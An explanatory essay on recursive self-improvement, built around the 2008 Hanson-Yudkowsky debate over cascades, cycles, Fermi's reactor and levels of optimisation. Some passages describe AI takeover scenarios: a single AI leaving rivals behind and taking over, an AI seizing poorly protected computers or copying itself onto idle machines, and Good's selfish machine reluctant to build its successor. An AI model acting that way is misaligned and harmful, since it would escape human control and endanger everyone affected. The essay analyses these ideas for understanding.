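# Recursive self-improvement as a feedback loop to the optimiser, and how it differs from a cascade

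## The 2008 debate and the ideas it rests on

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system improves its own ability to make improvements. The term comes from writing on artificial intelligence, where the usual example is an AI system good enough at AI research to build a better version of itself, which then builds a better one still. People now use the term in several senses, some much looser than others. One of the more exact senses goes back to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this sense, self-improvement is recursive if the improvements feed back to change whatever has been producing them.

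Yudkowsky distinguished two ways in which one improvement can lead to another. In a cascade, each of a series of different improvements makes the next easier. Farming, for example, led to writing over some thousands of years, because it fed larger and more settled populations, which had stores and debts to record. But the people who invented writing had much the same brains as the people who first planted crops. He kept the word "recursion" for loops in which the products of a search change the thing that does the searching. For example, if a program that improves other programs by rewriting them succeeds in improving its own code, a better rewriter does the next round of work.

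### Optimisation processes and optimisation chains

Yudkowsky's distinction relies on a general term for whatever does the searching, which he supplied a few months before the debate. An optimisation process is anything that searches among possibilities and reliably finds ones that score high on some measure. *Optimization and the Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates this with a car. If its parts were taken apart and reassembled at random, the result would almost certainly not carry anyone anywhere. Working cars are a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of those parts, yet engineers reliably produce them. On this account, the power of an optimisation process is its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities.

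An optimiser does not have to think to meet the definition. Natural selection qualifies because, over many generations, it produces organisms that are very good at replicating, while a random assembly of the same molecules would not be good at anything. A human designer also qualifies, though the measure of what counts as good is more complicated. Yudkowsky granted that neither measure is fully consistent, so the definition fits both only approximately.

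Natural selection is far slower than human design. It takes hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. An optimiser's effect also depends on whether its results accumulate. A cat learns throughout its life, but that learning is lost when it dies, so cats' brains have had little lasting effect on the world. Humans pass on their skills through language and writing, so each generation can start where the last one stopped.

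An optimisation chain is a series of optimisation processes in which each one produces or shapes the next. In a short chain, a programmer writes a chess program, which then searches for good moves. The long chain that matters most in the debate begins with natural selection, which shaped the human brain. People then built up knowledge and used it to make tools. Knowledge and tools belong in the chain because a person with algebra or a computer can find solutions they would miss without them.

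### Feedback and growth

Feedback occurs when the output of a process affects how the process runs afterwards. In negative feedback, the effect works against the original change. For example, a thermostat switches off the heating as the room warms, which keeps the temperature near its setting. In positive feedback, the effect adds to the original change, as when unpaid interest is added to a debt and then bears interest too.

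Positive feedback makes the rate of growth depend on the level already reached. Suppose a workshop owns 100 machine tools. If an outside supplier delivers ten more each year, the workshop has 200 after ten years and 400 after thirty. If the workshop instead makes its own tools, and every ten tools can make one more in a year, it gains ten in the first year, eleven in the second and about twelve in the third, because the new tools are also used to make tools. It has about 259 after ten years and about 1,745 after thirty. With negative feedback, each addition makes the next one smaller. If the building holds only 200 tools, and the workshop can fill just half of the remaining space each year, the total goes from 100 to 150, then 175, then about 188.

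Positive feedback does not always lead to runaway growth. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor. A neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom gives off more neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The multiplication factor, written *k*, is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. When *k* is below one, each generation of neutrons is smaller than the one before. At the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod drawn out of the reactor six inches at a time. At each step the neutron level rose and then settled at a new steady value. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches, which raised *k* to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the shutdown twenty-eight minutes later.

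The speed of growth also depends on how long each round of feedback takes. Fermi's reaction grew slowly because it depended on the small share of neutrons, about 0.6%, that uranium gives off after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky wanted a simple case in which readers could see a loop fail to sustain itself and then succeed, and he said explicitly that he was not arguing by analogy from uranium to minds.

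### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might enter such a loop is much older than the debate. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes a timeline of early arguments, which lists Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and then a 1959 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs.

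Good described the process in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He supposed that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times as much, and one with that of a baby Newton only a little more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Scientific development would then become "explosive", meaning far faster than any seen before. His guess for the date was 1978. He noticed that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Good therefore distinguished a machine that builds a better successor from one that changes itself, although he treated the difference as a practical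 detail.

Later writers quote the argument Good made in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, he argued, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

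This argument depends on the step from "better machines" to "explosion". If the first machine can design a better one, that gives one improvement and perhaps a second, but whether the improvements amount to an explosion depends on their size. Suppose the second machine is better than the first by ten points on some scale, the third better than the second by five, the fourth better than the third by two and a half, and so on. The machines keep improving, but none is ever more than twenty points better than the first. For an explosion, each gain in intelligence has to yield a large enough gain in the ability to design the next machine. The philosopher David Chalmers later named one form of this premise the proportionality thesis, which says that among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Yudkowsky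 also took this to be the open question, and described it as a question about the returns on reinvesting cognitive improvements in further improvement.

### Where the phrase comes from

"Recursive self-improvement" entered the vocabulary with Yudkowsky's writing on what he called seed AI. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of how authors have named these ideas since 1965, credits the phrase to a book chapter published in 2007, though an earlier version of the chapter is dated 2002. That version, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), defined a seed AI as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky had already used "seed AI" in a mailing-list announcement of September 1998, *Coding A Transhuman AI*, but the companion term there was "self-enhancement". *Coding a Transhuman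 AI 2.0a* (2000) described a "self-improving" AI.

In the 2002 chapter, Yudkowsky explains the mechanism. Human programmers write every component of the first version. When the AI improves a component, it becomes one of that component's causes. From then on, anything the programmers or the AI do to make the AI more capable also improves one of the component's causes, and may let the AI improve the component again. Yudkowsky expected little from this at first, because one round of secondary gains need not lead to another, and an AI that had reworked only a few small parts of itself would gain little compared with what its programmers could add. He called recursive self-improvement a consequence of seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

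He also contrasted the idea with the growth of human culture. Knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, and this positive feedback has produced very fast growth, but human brains have stayed essentially constant. Yudkowsky called such processes weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains would also raise the intelligence of whatever produced them. The difference between farming leading to writing and a program rewriting itself was already recognisable in this distinction, six years before the debate.

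### The exchange on Overcoming Bias

Hanson and Yudkowsky had long known each other's views. Both appear in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, which comes from an email list where participants argued about what smarter-than-human intelligence would do to the world. By 2008 they were writing on the same blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their posts from November and December 2008, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller, make up most of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was slang for an AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly.

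Both men expected major change. Earlier in 2008, in a passage that Cunningham quotes, Hanson had written that the world economy was doubling about every fifteen years and might come to double every month or even every week. Yudkowsky objected that one figure could not apply to every possible cause of faster growth. In *Optimization and the Singularity*, he suggested that a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points, might reduce the doubling time to about seven years. But he saw no reason why a self-improving AI should be limited to a doubling time of one month.

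Yudkowsky and Hanson differed most over where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky took seriously a sudden local takeoff, in which a single AI, or the small project that built it, improves so fast that it leaves everyone else behind. Hanson expected growth to be spread across an economy, with many firms and machines each contributing a little and copying from one another. In Yudkowsky's later summary of Hanson's view, which he noted Hanson had not confirmed, no single AI contributes more than a tiny part of the total progress in computer science, and AI systems gradually raise the growth rate of the whole economy. If one project can pull far ahead of the rest, the goals of its AI matter to everybody, and there may be little chance to correct a mistake. Widely shared growth would let competition and trade continue, at a much higher speed, with no one in a position to take over.

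Hanson opened the debate on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool. He observed that some tools help improve others, and that they can form a ring in which A aids B, B aids C, C aids D, and D aids A. When the ring is short and the help is strong, the whole set can improve in a burst. UberTool plans to push its own tools through such a burst in private, until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor of this. He said that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had been large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

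Over the next few days Hanson offered the real case of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team on that plan for years, and in 1968 he demonstrated hypertext, video conferencing and the mouse to an audience of a thousand. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without having displaced anyone. Hanson argued that this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if the UberTool plan was unreasonable, it was reasonable to fear that a small team of AI minds, or a single one, would improve itself and take over the world.

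Yudkowsky's answer began in a comment. On 16 November Hanson had listed factors that make the winner of a technological race pull further ahead of its rivals, and Yudkowsky proposed adding several more, including "recursivity". He described this as how quickly a competitor's output becomes, in some sense, a resource for that competitor or a change to its structure. He thought that recursivity, together with the advantage that past wins give in later contests, explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson added many of the suggestions to his list, but replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and could not see that AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

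The difficulty was real because UberTool already had a loop, in which its tools improved the tools that improved them. If "recursion" covers any set of things that improve each other, economies have been recursive for as long as people have made tools, and the record of past growth, including Engelbart's failure, is fair evidence about what AI will do. But if it covers only loops that change the optimiser itself, human history has almost no examples, and Yudkowsky could argue that the record is weak evidence about a machine that rewrites its own design. He therefore had to say which loops count and why they should behave differently from the rest. He attempted this later in November in two posts, "Cascades, Cycles, Insight . . ." and ". . . Recursion, Magic", which classify the ways one improvement can lead to another.

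## Cascades, cycles and insights

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), the first of the two posts, Yudkowsky described three sources of sudden jumps in progress. In a cascade, one improvement opens the way to a different one. In a cycle, the same step repeats, and the output of each round becomes the input of the next. An insight is abstract knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve. All three can happen without a change to the optimiser. He covered recursion, which requires such a change, in the second post.

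### Cascades

Yudkowsky's main example of a cascade is the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material, and their lines separated only a few million years ago, yet human brains have a set of improvements that chimpanzee brains lack. He guessed that in the human line each improvement had led to the next. Apes already needed to model what other apes would do. Getting better at this may have helped our ancestors model themselves, which let them put one thought inside another and so made language possible. Language led to politics, politics rewarded those who could outwit their rivals, and in time people came to prefer witty mates. Yudkowsky offered this sequence only as an illustration, because fossils give little evidence of the order of events. He argued that the human advantage came from a series of improvements rather than a single one, and that this series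 never started in chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky also claimed that a cascade can look like a jump even though the optimisation pressure behind it stays constant. In his image, our ancestors walked at a constant rate and "fell up the stairs". Suppose natural selection takes 1,000 generations to find each useful change. Ten unrelated changes, each worth one point of ability, add ten points in 10,000 generations. But if each change puts a better one within reach, so that the first is worth one point, the second two, the third four, and so on, ten changes add 1,023 points in the same time, and half of the gain comes in the last 1,000 generations. The fossils would show a sudden rise, even though selection found changes at the same rate throughout.

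This claim needs some care, because in his own example politics increased the selection pressure for outwitting others. That changed which traits natural selection favoured, but on his account it did not change how selection worked or speed it up. Selection still depended on random variation and on some animals leaving more offspring than others.

Yudkowsky thought it very difficult to predict which improvements will cascade. He also admitted that the human lineage is a sample of one, produced by an optimiser very different from human thought. It is therefore some evidence that cascades can produce large jumps, but it helps little in judging how often they do.

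His second example is farming. It led to writing, and it produced surpluses and cities, which allowed some people to specialise. Yudkowsky doubted that a hundred times as many people would accumulate knowledge a hundred times as fast, especially before writing. He suspected that one person who spends a lifetime on a subject adds more than a hundred farmers who think about it now and then. On this view, history sped up after farming largely because of what farming led to.

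Hanson disagreed about the causes. In a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he said farming interested him because growth rates suddenly rose by two orders of magnitude, and that by "farming" he meant whatever caused the rise at the time. He accepted that writing was part of the cascade, but called it "historically implausible" as the main cause of the faster growth. He thought specialisation was more promising, but still found it hard to see as the main cause.

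The dates support Hanson on writing, which came thousands of years after the first crops and so cannot explain why growth sped up when farming began. But the two men were asking partly different questions, since Hanson wanted to explain faster economic growth and Yudkowsky the faster accumulation of knowledge. A farming society's population might grow quickly for a very long time while the society learned slowly, and writing could then transform its learning without having caused its growth.

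Michael Vassar, another commenter, doubted both accounts. He pointed out that small numbers of unspecialised nomads had contributed a great deal, including ironworking, riding and stirrups. He also thought Hanson's population figures were close to worthless, since experts could not agree on the population of the Americas in 1491 to within a factor of ten. Hanson replied that an error of a factor of three would matter little. Vassar answered that common estimates for the Americas had risen from a few million to between 10 and 100 million in about twenty years, a much larger error. The size of the jump that Hanson and Yudkowsky were trying to explain is therefore uncertain too.

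### Cycles and the Chicago pile

In Yudkowsky's simplest example of a cycle, someone uses a potato and an hour's work to make a potato clock, sells the clock for two potatoes, and starts again. He described cycles as a special case of cascades, with very high regularity. In both, one event brings about another. Each round of clock-making leads to another just like it, whereas farming led to writing only once, and writing did not lead to a second invention of farming. Yudkowsky thought economists like to study cycles because they can watch several rounds, measure what each returns and predict the next.

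A cycle can produce a sudden change even though the same thing happens every time. Yudkowsky used the example of Fermi's reactor, which physicists built by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Fermi calculated that *k*, the multiplication factor, would reach one between the 56th and 57th layers, so the reactor would behave very differently with 57 layers than with 56.

While *k* was still below one, the neutron level settled after each withdrawal of the control rod. According to a Department of Energy history, Fermi told the others in advance where it would stop. The level settles because uranium gives off some neutrons on its own. Suppose this source adds 100 neutrons in each generation, and *k* is 0.9. Once the pile has 1,000 neutrons, they lead to 900 in the next generation, the source adds 100, and the total stays at 1,000. The level settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times what the source adds,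 which is ten times when *k* is 0.9, a hundred times when it is 0.99, and about 1,667 times when it is 0.9994.

When *k* is above one, no such level exists, because each generation more than replaces itself even without the source. Fermi's *k* of 1.0006 means that 10,000 neutrons led to 10,006 in the next generation. At that rate, the number of neutrons takes about 1,155 generations to double (the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 1.0006). Doubling took two minutes, so the average generation lasted about a tenth of a second, and the few delayed neutrons pulled this average up.

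In his work on intelligence explosions, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes a feedback loop's generation time, which is the time it takes to go round once, from its doubling time. A loop that doubles its input in one second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples its input in two seconds, but the second loop's generation time is twice as long.

If the neutron level doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, it doubled 14 times, a rise of about 16,000-fold. The Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* gives the same *k* and duration, and puts the power at about half a watt. However, Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) reports that the pile ran critical for only four and a half minutes. At the same doubling time, that would be a rise of about fivefold. The 28 minutes also run from when the rod came out, before Fermi had confirmed that the reaction was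 sustaining itself, so 16,000-fold is best treated as an upper estimate.

The example shows how a smooth process can have a sharp threshold. Suppose two piles start empty, each with a source that adds one neutron per generation. In the first, *k* is 0.9994, and in the second it is 1.0006. After one minute, the first has about 490 neutrons and the second about 690. After 28 minutes, the first has levelled off at about 1,700, while the second has about 27 million. Early on, a rise that will level off looks much like one that will continue, so Fermi worked out the rate of rise several times over a few minutes before he announced that the reaction was self-sustaining.

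### Why discoveries do not cycle exactly

Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would behave somewhat differently from the pile, because discoveries vary much more than fissions do. A programmer can speed up a program by removing an unnecessary calculation, but can remove it only once. The next improvement has to be a new one, and it may be much larger or much smaller. He therefore did not expect an AI's abilities to grow along a smooth curve that someone could calculate beforehand.

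He still thought that *k* might be useful as a rough average. If improvements led to further improvements regularly enough, an observer could ignore the differences between them and count how many each one leads to. Suppose an AI makes 100 improvements to itself, which make another 80 possible, which make another 64 possible, and so on. Here *k* is 0.8, and the series runs out after about 500 improvements. If *k* were 1.2, the series would keep growing. But this count gives a change that saves a thousandth of the running time the same weight as one that halves it. An AI could find a growing number of improvements and still gain less from them, so the average would also have to take account of their size.

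Fermi had a further advantage, as several commenters noticed, because he could measure his materials and calculate, before the pile was finished, where *k* would pass one. One commenter, Tyrrell, remarked that the story could as easily support Hanson, since Fermi had a tested model and a definite prediction, and complained that Yudkowsky had not shown where Hanson's reasoning went wrong. Chris Hibbert replied that Hanson had nothing like Fermi's model either, only a rough line through a few historical events. But he agreed that Yudkowsky had produced no numbers, and that the story made a sudden takeoff plausible without showing that it was likely. This seems fair. The pile shows that a regular process can have a threshold, but not whether AI research has one or where it would be.

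Economists have tried to answer a related question about the economy as a whole. Yudkowsky had written that economists mostly treat better technology as something scientists and engineers supply from outside. He withdrew the remark after Hanson and another commenter referred him to work on endogenous growth, which models how an economy produces the new ideas that make it grow. Hibbert doubted that these models could help, because none of them includes a threshold as Fermi's did. Hanson agreed that they were far less precise than the model of fission, but considered them at least as well thought out, and as well tested against reality, as Yudkowsky's theories.

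### Insights

Yudkowsky's standard example of an insight is Newton's calculus. Newton used it to study motion and gravity, but the same methods work for any quantity that changes continuously, such as the temperature of a cooling drink. In a cascade, one solution leads to the next, and someone still has to find each one. An insight can make many solutions easier to find at once, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

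Suppose that 100 problems take ten days each to solve separately, or 1,000 days in total. If an insight takes 200 days to find but reduces each problem to one day, the total falls to 300 days. For ten problems, the same insight would not be worth finding, since it would raise the total from 100 days to 210. The value of an insight therefore depends on how many problems it covers. Hanson made this point in reply. He thought insights probably follow something like a power law, with a few that apply very widely and many that apply only to a narrow set of problems. He argued that the wide ones give a lasting advantage, but the narrow ones help only as long as people care about those problems.

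Natural selection rarely finds anything like calculus, because it keeps whatever small change helps now. Yudkowsky illustrated this with imaginary creatures that evolve addition one special case at a time, such as adding five to a number and later adding six to an odd number. A person who understands addition does not need these special cases. But once the creatures have enough of them to handle almost every sum they meet, a general ability to add would bring no reproductive advantage, so it never evolves.

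The nearest equivalent he found in evolution was the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins according to genetic instructions. It could make a far wider range of proteins than cells were using when it first evolved, so later mutations could produce new proteins without new machinery to build them. One commenter suggested adding the Hox genes, which help lay out an animal's body. With these, evolution can keep a useful body plan, such as six legs, and vary the length of all the legs together rather than one at a time.

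But Yudkowsky thought that even these fell short of human insight. A ribosome makes new proteins easier to try, but natural selection still has to try them one by one. When people apply a powerful insight, they often hardly need to search. Someone who knows calculus can find the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation instead of testing points along it.

Insights can also lead to other insights, so they often cascade. Yudkowsky denied that they quite cycle, since nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus that is twice as powerful, then three times. The closest thing Hibbert knew to a repeated pattern came from the physicist Lee Smolin, who describes much of the history of physics as a series of unifications, in which someone shows that two apparently different things are the same. Newton, for example, explained falling objects and the orbits of planets with one theory of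 gravity. According to Hibbert, Einstein set out to find more unifications and succeeded twice, but physicists have not managed another on that scale since their theories of electromagnetism and the strong nuclear force. This fits Yudkowsky's view quite well, because physicists could reuse the general strategy but could not rely on it to work each time.

### Does a chain reaction count as recursion?

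The Chicago pile came up again in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from 5 December 2008 in which Yudkowsky tried to explain recursion by comparing it to compound interest, and mentioned fission chain reactions as a similar process in nature. One commenter objected that a chain reaction is not recursive, because an atom that has split cannot split again and the pile only uses up a resource that was there from the start. The commenter compared the reaction to a forest fire in very dry wood.

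The commenter was mainly objecting to the idea that an AI could become ten times as intelligent within hours or weeks. Without new resources, the AI would have to double its intelligence at least every few days. Doubling once a day corresponds to an annual growth rate of roughly 10^100, which the commenter found hard to believe. The commenter thought a more likely explanation for such a burst was a "resource overhang", an existing stock of something useful, such as poorly protected computers, that an AI could take.

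The annual figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The neutron level in the pile doubled every two minutes, and at that rate it would have risen in a year by a factor with about 79,000 digits. That could not have happened, but extrapolating the rate to a year shows only that the growth must end, not that it can't be very fast for a few minutes or weeks.

The objection also does not prevent the pile from being a cycle. A cycle must repeat the same kind of step, but it can use new materials each time. The potato in the first clock does not come back either. In the pile, neutrons return to split more atoms, while the uranium is the fuel. Even if the pile had run at half a watt for the full 28 minutes, it would have split fewer than one in ten trillion of its atoms of uranium-235, the kind that splits most easily. The limited supply of uranium would eventually have stopped the reaction, but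 it had almost no effect on how the reaction grew that afternoon.

The commenter was still right that the pile is not recursive in the sense of a loop that changes an optimiser. The pile does not search for anything, so it has no optimiser for the neutrons to change. The neutrons also did not noticeably change *k*, which depended on the number of layers and the position of the control rod. They multiplied because Fermi had the rod pulled out, and each new neutron was no better at splitting atoms than the first.

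An AI could grow in the same way. Suppose a program copies itself onto idle computers, and each copy does the same. The number of copies might double every hour until no idle computers were left. This would be a cycle running on a resource overhang. It could be dangerous, but every copy would search for improvements in the same way as the original. The process would be recursive only if the program used some of its results to get better at finding improvements.

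## Recursion as a loop back to the optimiser

Yudkowsky explained recursion mainly through examples. In a post of 1 December 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he called it the sort of thing that happens when someone asks an AI to redesign its own cognitive algorithms, the procedures by which it thinks and learns. The example is clear, but it leaves open whether scientists who improve their methods, or a company that improves its own tools, are doing the same thing to a smaller degree. Later usage does not settle the question. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, says in its commentary *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that people define the term in very different ways and agree only that it involves feedback.

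Yudkowsky's posts support a more general definition, in which recursion occurs when the output of an optimisation chain changes an optimiser near the start of that chain. This wording is a reconstruction. He came closest to it in the same post, where he described the steps from natural selection to finished technology as a chain of equations, with progress at each step driving progress at the next. He wrote that in a self-improving AI, the final output becomes the rate of progress at the first step.

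In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Hanson suggested that "recursive" might instead mean that growth accelerates, or that several causes of growth form a loop in which each encourages the next. Yudkowsky rejected both readings, under which many cascades and most economies would count as recursive. He suggested thinking of recursion as a difference between two versions of a system. For example, two laboratories might have identical AIs, each of which writes better code for training AIs. One laboratory uses the new code to train its next AI, while the other stores it unused. Only the first laboratory has a loop, even though both AIs did the same work.

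### The parts of the definition

Under this definition, recursion requires a chain of optimisers whose output feeds back and changes an optimiser near the start of the chain. Without a chain of optimisers, there can be feedback but no recursion, as in the Chicago pile.

The chain must also produce an output that improves the optimiser. Yudkowsky compared a weak AI with access to its own code to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain, since neither would know what to change. Hanson used much the same point against him, arguing that a system fully able to change its own design might not have nearly enough wisdom to do so usefully.

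An optimiser can produce something useful that does not improve the optimiser itself. Bayes's theorem gives a rule for revising beliefs in light of new evidence, and a mind that followed it exactly would reason better than any person does. But as Yudkowsky observed, the person who discovered it did not begin to think that way, because nobody had the knowledge or power to rewrite a brain. Changing itself would be much easier for a program, since its code is a file that it may be able to edit.

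A commenter named Drucker doubted that an AI could improve itself so easily. He argued that the parts of a complex program depend on one another, so replacing one tends to break the rest, and an AI that modified itself would produce far more broken versions than working ones. Yudkowsky replied that programmers often design software so that its parts can be replaced separately, and that an AI which understood its own workings would not be making changes at random. He conceded that the parts of a badly written AI might be as interdependent as Drucker feared, and that such an AI would gain much less from self-improvement even if it could modify itself.

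An optimiser's output can feed back to it without changing how it optimises. Yudkowsky distinguished an optimiser's resources, such as computing power, from its efficiency, meaning how well it uses them. A program that copies itself onto idle computers gains only resources, but it changes the optimiser itself if it finds and adopts a better search method.

This line is harder to draw for brains because all learning physically changes them. Another commenter, Pearson, pointed out that people grow new cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and that people born blind who read Braille devote more of the brain to their fingers. Yudkowsky answered that by a "constant" brain he meant one whose rules for adapting stay the same, even though its connections change. Pearson replied that nobody knew whether the brain has such fixed rules. The definition needs them, or something like them,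 because otherwise all learning would count as changing the optimiser.

The requirement that the optimiser be near the start mainly excludes science. Scientists use discoveries to improve their methods, then use those methods to make more discoveries, so science has an output, a return path and a change in how people search. But the change goes back only as far as the methods. Yudkowsky compared the human brain to a protected interpreter. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, which programmers can rewrite without changing the interpreter. Similarly, science has changed what people know and how they investigate, but not the design of the brain.

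### The five levels

Yudkowsky divided the work behind any solved problem into five levels to show where a loop might feed back. He described the boundaries between them as partly arbitrary. The table lists the levels for a person who builds a bridge and an AI that writes a chess program.

| Level | A person builds a bridge | An AI writes a chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive: what designs the mind | Natural selection | The AI's programmers |
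| Cognitive: the algorithms by which the mind thinks and learns | The workings of the brain, mostly hidden from the person | The AI's own algorithms |
| Metaknowledge: how to find things out | Mathematics and scientific method | Ways of tackling programming problems |
| Knowledge: facts and theories | How gravity works | How chess works, and how to search through possible moves |
| Object: the problem itself | The bridge | The chess program |

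The programmers have five levels of their own. Their work of writing the AI is an object-level task for them and the metacognitive level for the AI, so the two chains join into one that runs from natural selection to the chess program. However well the chess program plays, it does not change anything earlier in the chain.

Suppose someone asks the AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. At first this is another object-level problem, and the AI works on it as it worked on chess, with its existing knowledge and algorithms. But the AI stores its own memories with the old algorithm, which Yudkowsky called X. If it finds a better algorithm, X+1, it can install that algorithm in itself. Its object-level work has then changed its cognitive level, which only its programmers could do before. The AI can then use its better memory to look for the next improvement.

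Yudkowsky said that at this point the AI's metacognitive level and its object level have become the same thing. The AI now does a job its programmers used to do, so a new and much shorter chain can begin with the AI itself. The AI is still a late link in the long chain that begins with natural selection, and the loop does not run all the way back to natural selection or alter the programmers' brains. "Near the start" therefore has to mean near the start of whatever chain is now producing the improvements.

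The example also works only if the AI can recognise a better algorithm. Hal Finney, a professional programmer, asked in a comment what "better" would mean. A new algorithm might be good at storing memories and bad at retrieving them, or give better answers but take longer. He added that there were few standard algorithms he thought he could improve significantly. Yudkowsky replied that a reasonably sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for, and could judge a new algorithm by how much it helped with other tasks. If the AI lacked that understanding, he expected its programmers to keep doing most of the work.

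Finney's question shows that a return path needs a step where someone or something chooses what to install. If the AI proposes a hundred changes and people must test each one, the loop still exists, but it runs through those people and can go no faster than they can test.

### Why changes near the start might matter more

In ". . . Recursion, Magic", Yudkowsky described the levels as a causal tree. He claimed that changes closer to the root have greater effects because they spread through everything below. On this view, Engelbart's mouse changed a branch too far from the root to have a large effect.

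Suppose an engineer designs five tools, and workers use each tool for twenty jobs. Changing how a worker does one job might save an hour. A change to one tool that saves an hour on every job saves twenty hours. A change in how the engineer designs tools could save an hour on each of the hundred jobs, and it would also help with any tools the engineer designs later.

These figures assume that every job gets the full benefit. If only a tenth of the benefit survives each step down the tree, the change to the tool saves a tenth of an hour on each of twenty jobs, or two hours in all. The change to the engineer's method saves a hundredth of an hour on each of a hundred jobs, or one hour in all, the same as the change to a single job. A change nearer the root always reaches more things, but its total benefit is larger only if enough of it survives each step.

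Yudkowsky thought that a mind's cognitive level, the algorithms it thinks with, has a large effect on what it can achieve. As evidence, he pointed to cases where this level is poor. Telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment would not make it a scientist. When AI researchers filled programs with facts but gave them no good algorithms for using those facts, the programs showed no real intelligence. He argued that people underrate the cognitive level because they can notice a fact they have learned or a rule they are following, but cannot observe the algorithms by which the brain recognises a face or stores a memory.

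These examples show that knowledge is of little use without a good enough mind, but not that improving a mind that is already good enough does more than improving its methods by a similar amount. Yudkowsky's comparison with Einstein comes closer to showing the latter. He said that no existing training in rationality could turn an arbitrarily chosen person into Einstein, although he took the difference between them to be a few minor genetic quirks. If he was right, small differences in brain design can outweigh the best available methods. But Einstein also relied on centuries of earlier physics and would have achieved far less without it.

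A later scheme, *Levels of AI Self-Improvement*, keeps the idea that changes at higher levels have larger expected gains, but adds that they carry more risk, including the risk that the AI stops working. It also suggests that the returns from improving any one level diminish, while gains at different levels may multiply. For example, if changes at three levels each doubled an AI's performance, its performance would increase eightfold. That would be a reason to work on all the levels, including those far from the root.

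### Hanson's objection from history

Hanson had challenged the claim about depth months before the debate. Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Singularity*, from June 2008, said that a few changes, such as sex and science, had "hit back" to alter the process of optimisation itself, and that everything went faster afterwards. Hanson replied the same day with "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism". He took Yudkowsky to be ranking the causes of growth. The largest increases should come when a new kind of optimiser takes over, as natural selection and human culture did. Changes to how an existing optimiser works, such as sex or writing, should bring smaller increases, and ordinary inventions smaller ones still.

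Hanson compared this ranking with a list of the most dramatic events in the traditional fossil record. These were the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, thread-like chains of simple cells 3.5 billion years ago, single cells with a nucleus at 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction among such cells at 1.1 billion and animals at 0.6 billion. He counted perhaps two of the five as changes to how selection works, and none as the arrival of a new kind of optimiser. He acknowledged that the record was poor, and claimed only that it did not strongly support the ranking.

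Hanson put more weight on human history. He counted three major transitions (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) and thought growth rates had risen by similar proportions each time. On Yudkowsky's view, the arrival of humans should have mattered far more than the other two. Hanson also doubted that a scientific way of thinking had caused industry, since such thinking had appeared in many times and places without much effect. He guessed that the cause was a network of science-like specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough. He accepted that deeper changes are probably stronger, other things being equal, but thought the relationship was much weaker than Yudkowsky supposed.

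Farming is the most awkward case for Yudkowsky. It was an object-level invention that did not change the brain, yet Hanson estimated that it raised growth rates by two orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into his post, and that he had not been thinking of farming when he wrote about major innovations. He then suggested that farming might have reached the meta level in one sense, because it supported a hundred times as many people, and more brains can sometimes do more optimising. This makes the claim harder to test, because if a larger population counts as a change to the optimiser, many ordinary inventions will count too.

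Hanson asked why a future change to optimisers should be expected to speed up growth if past changes of this kind had no connection with the times when growth sped up.

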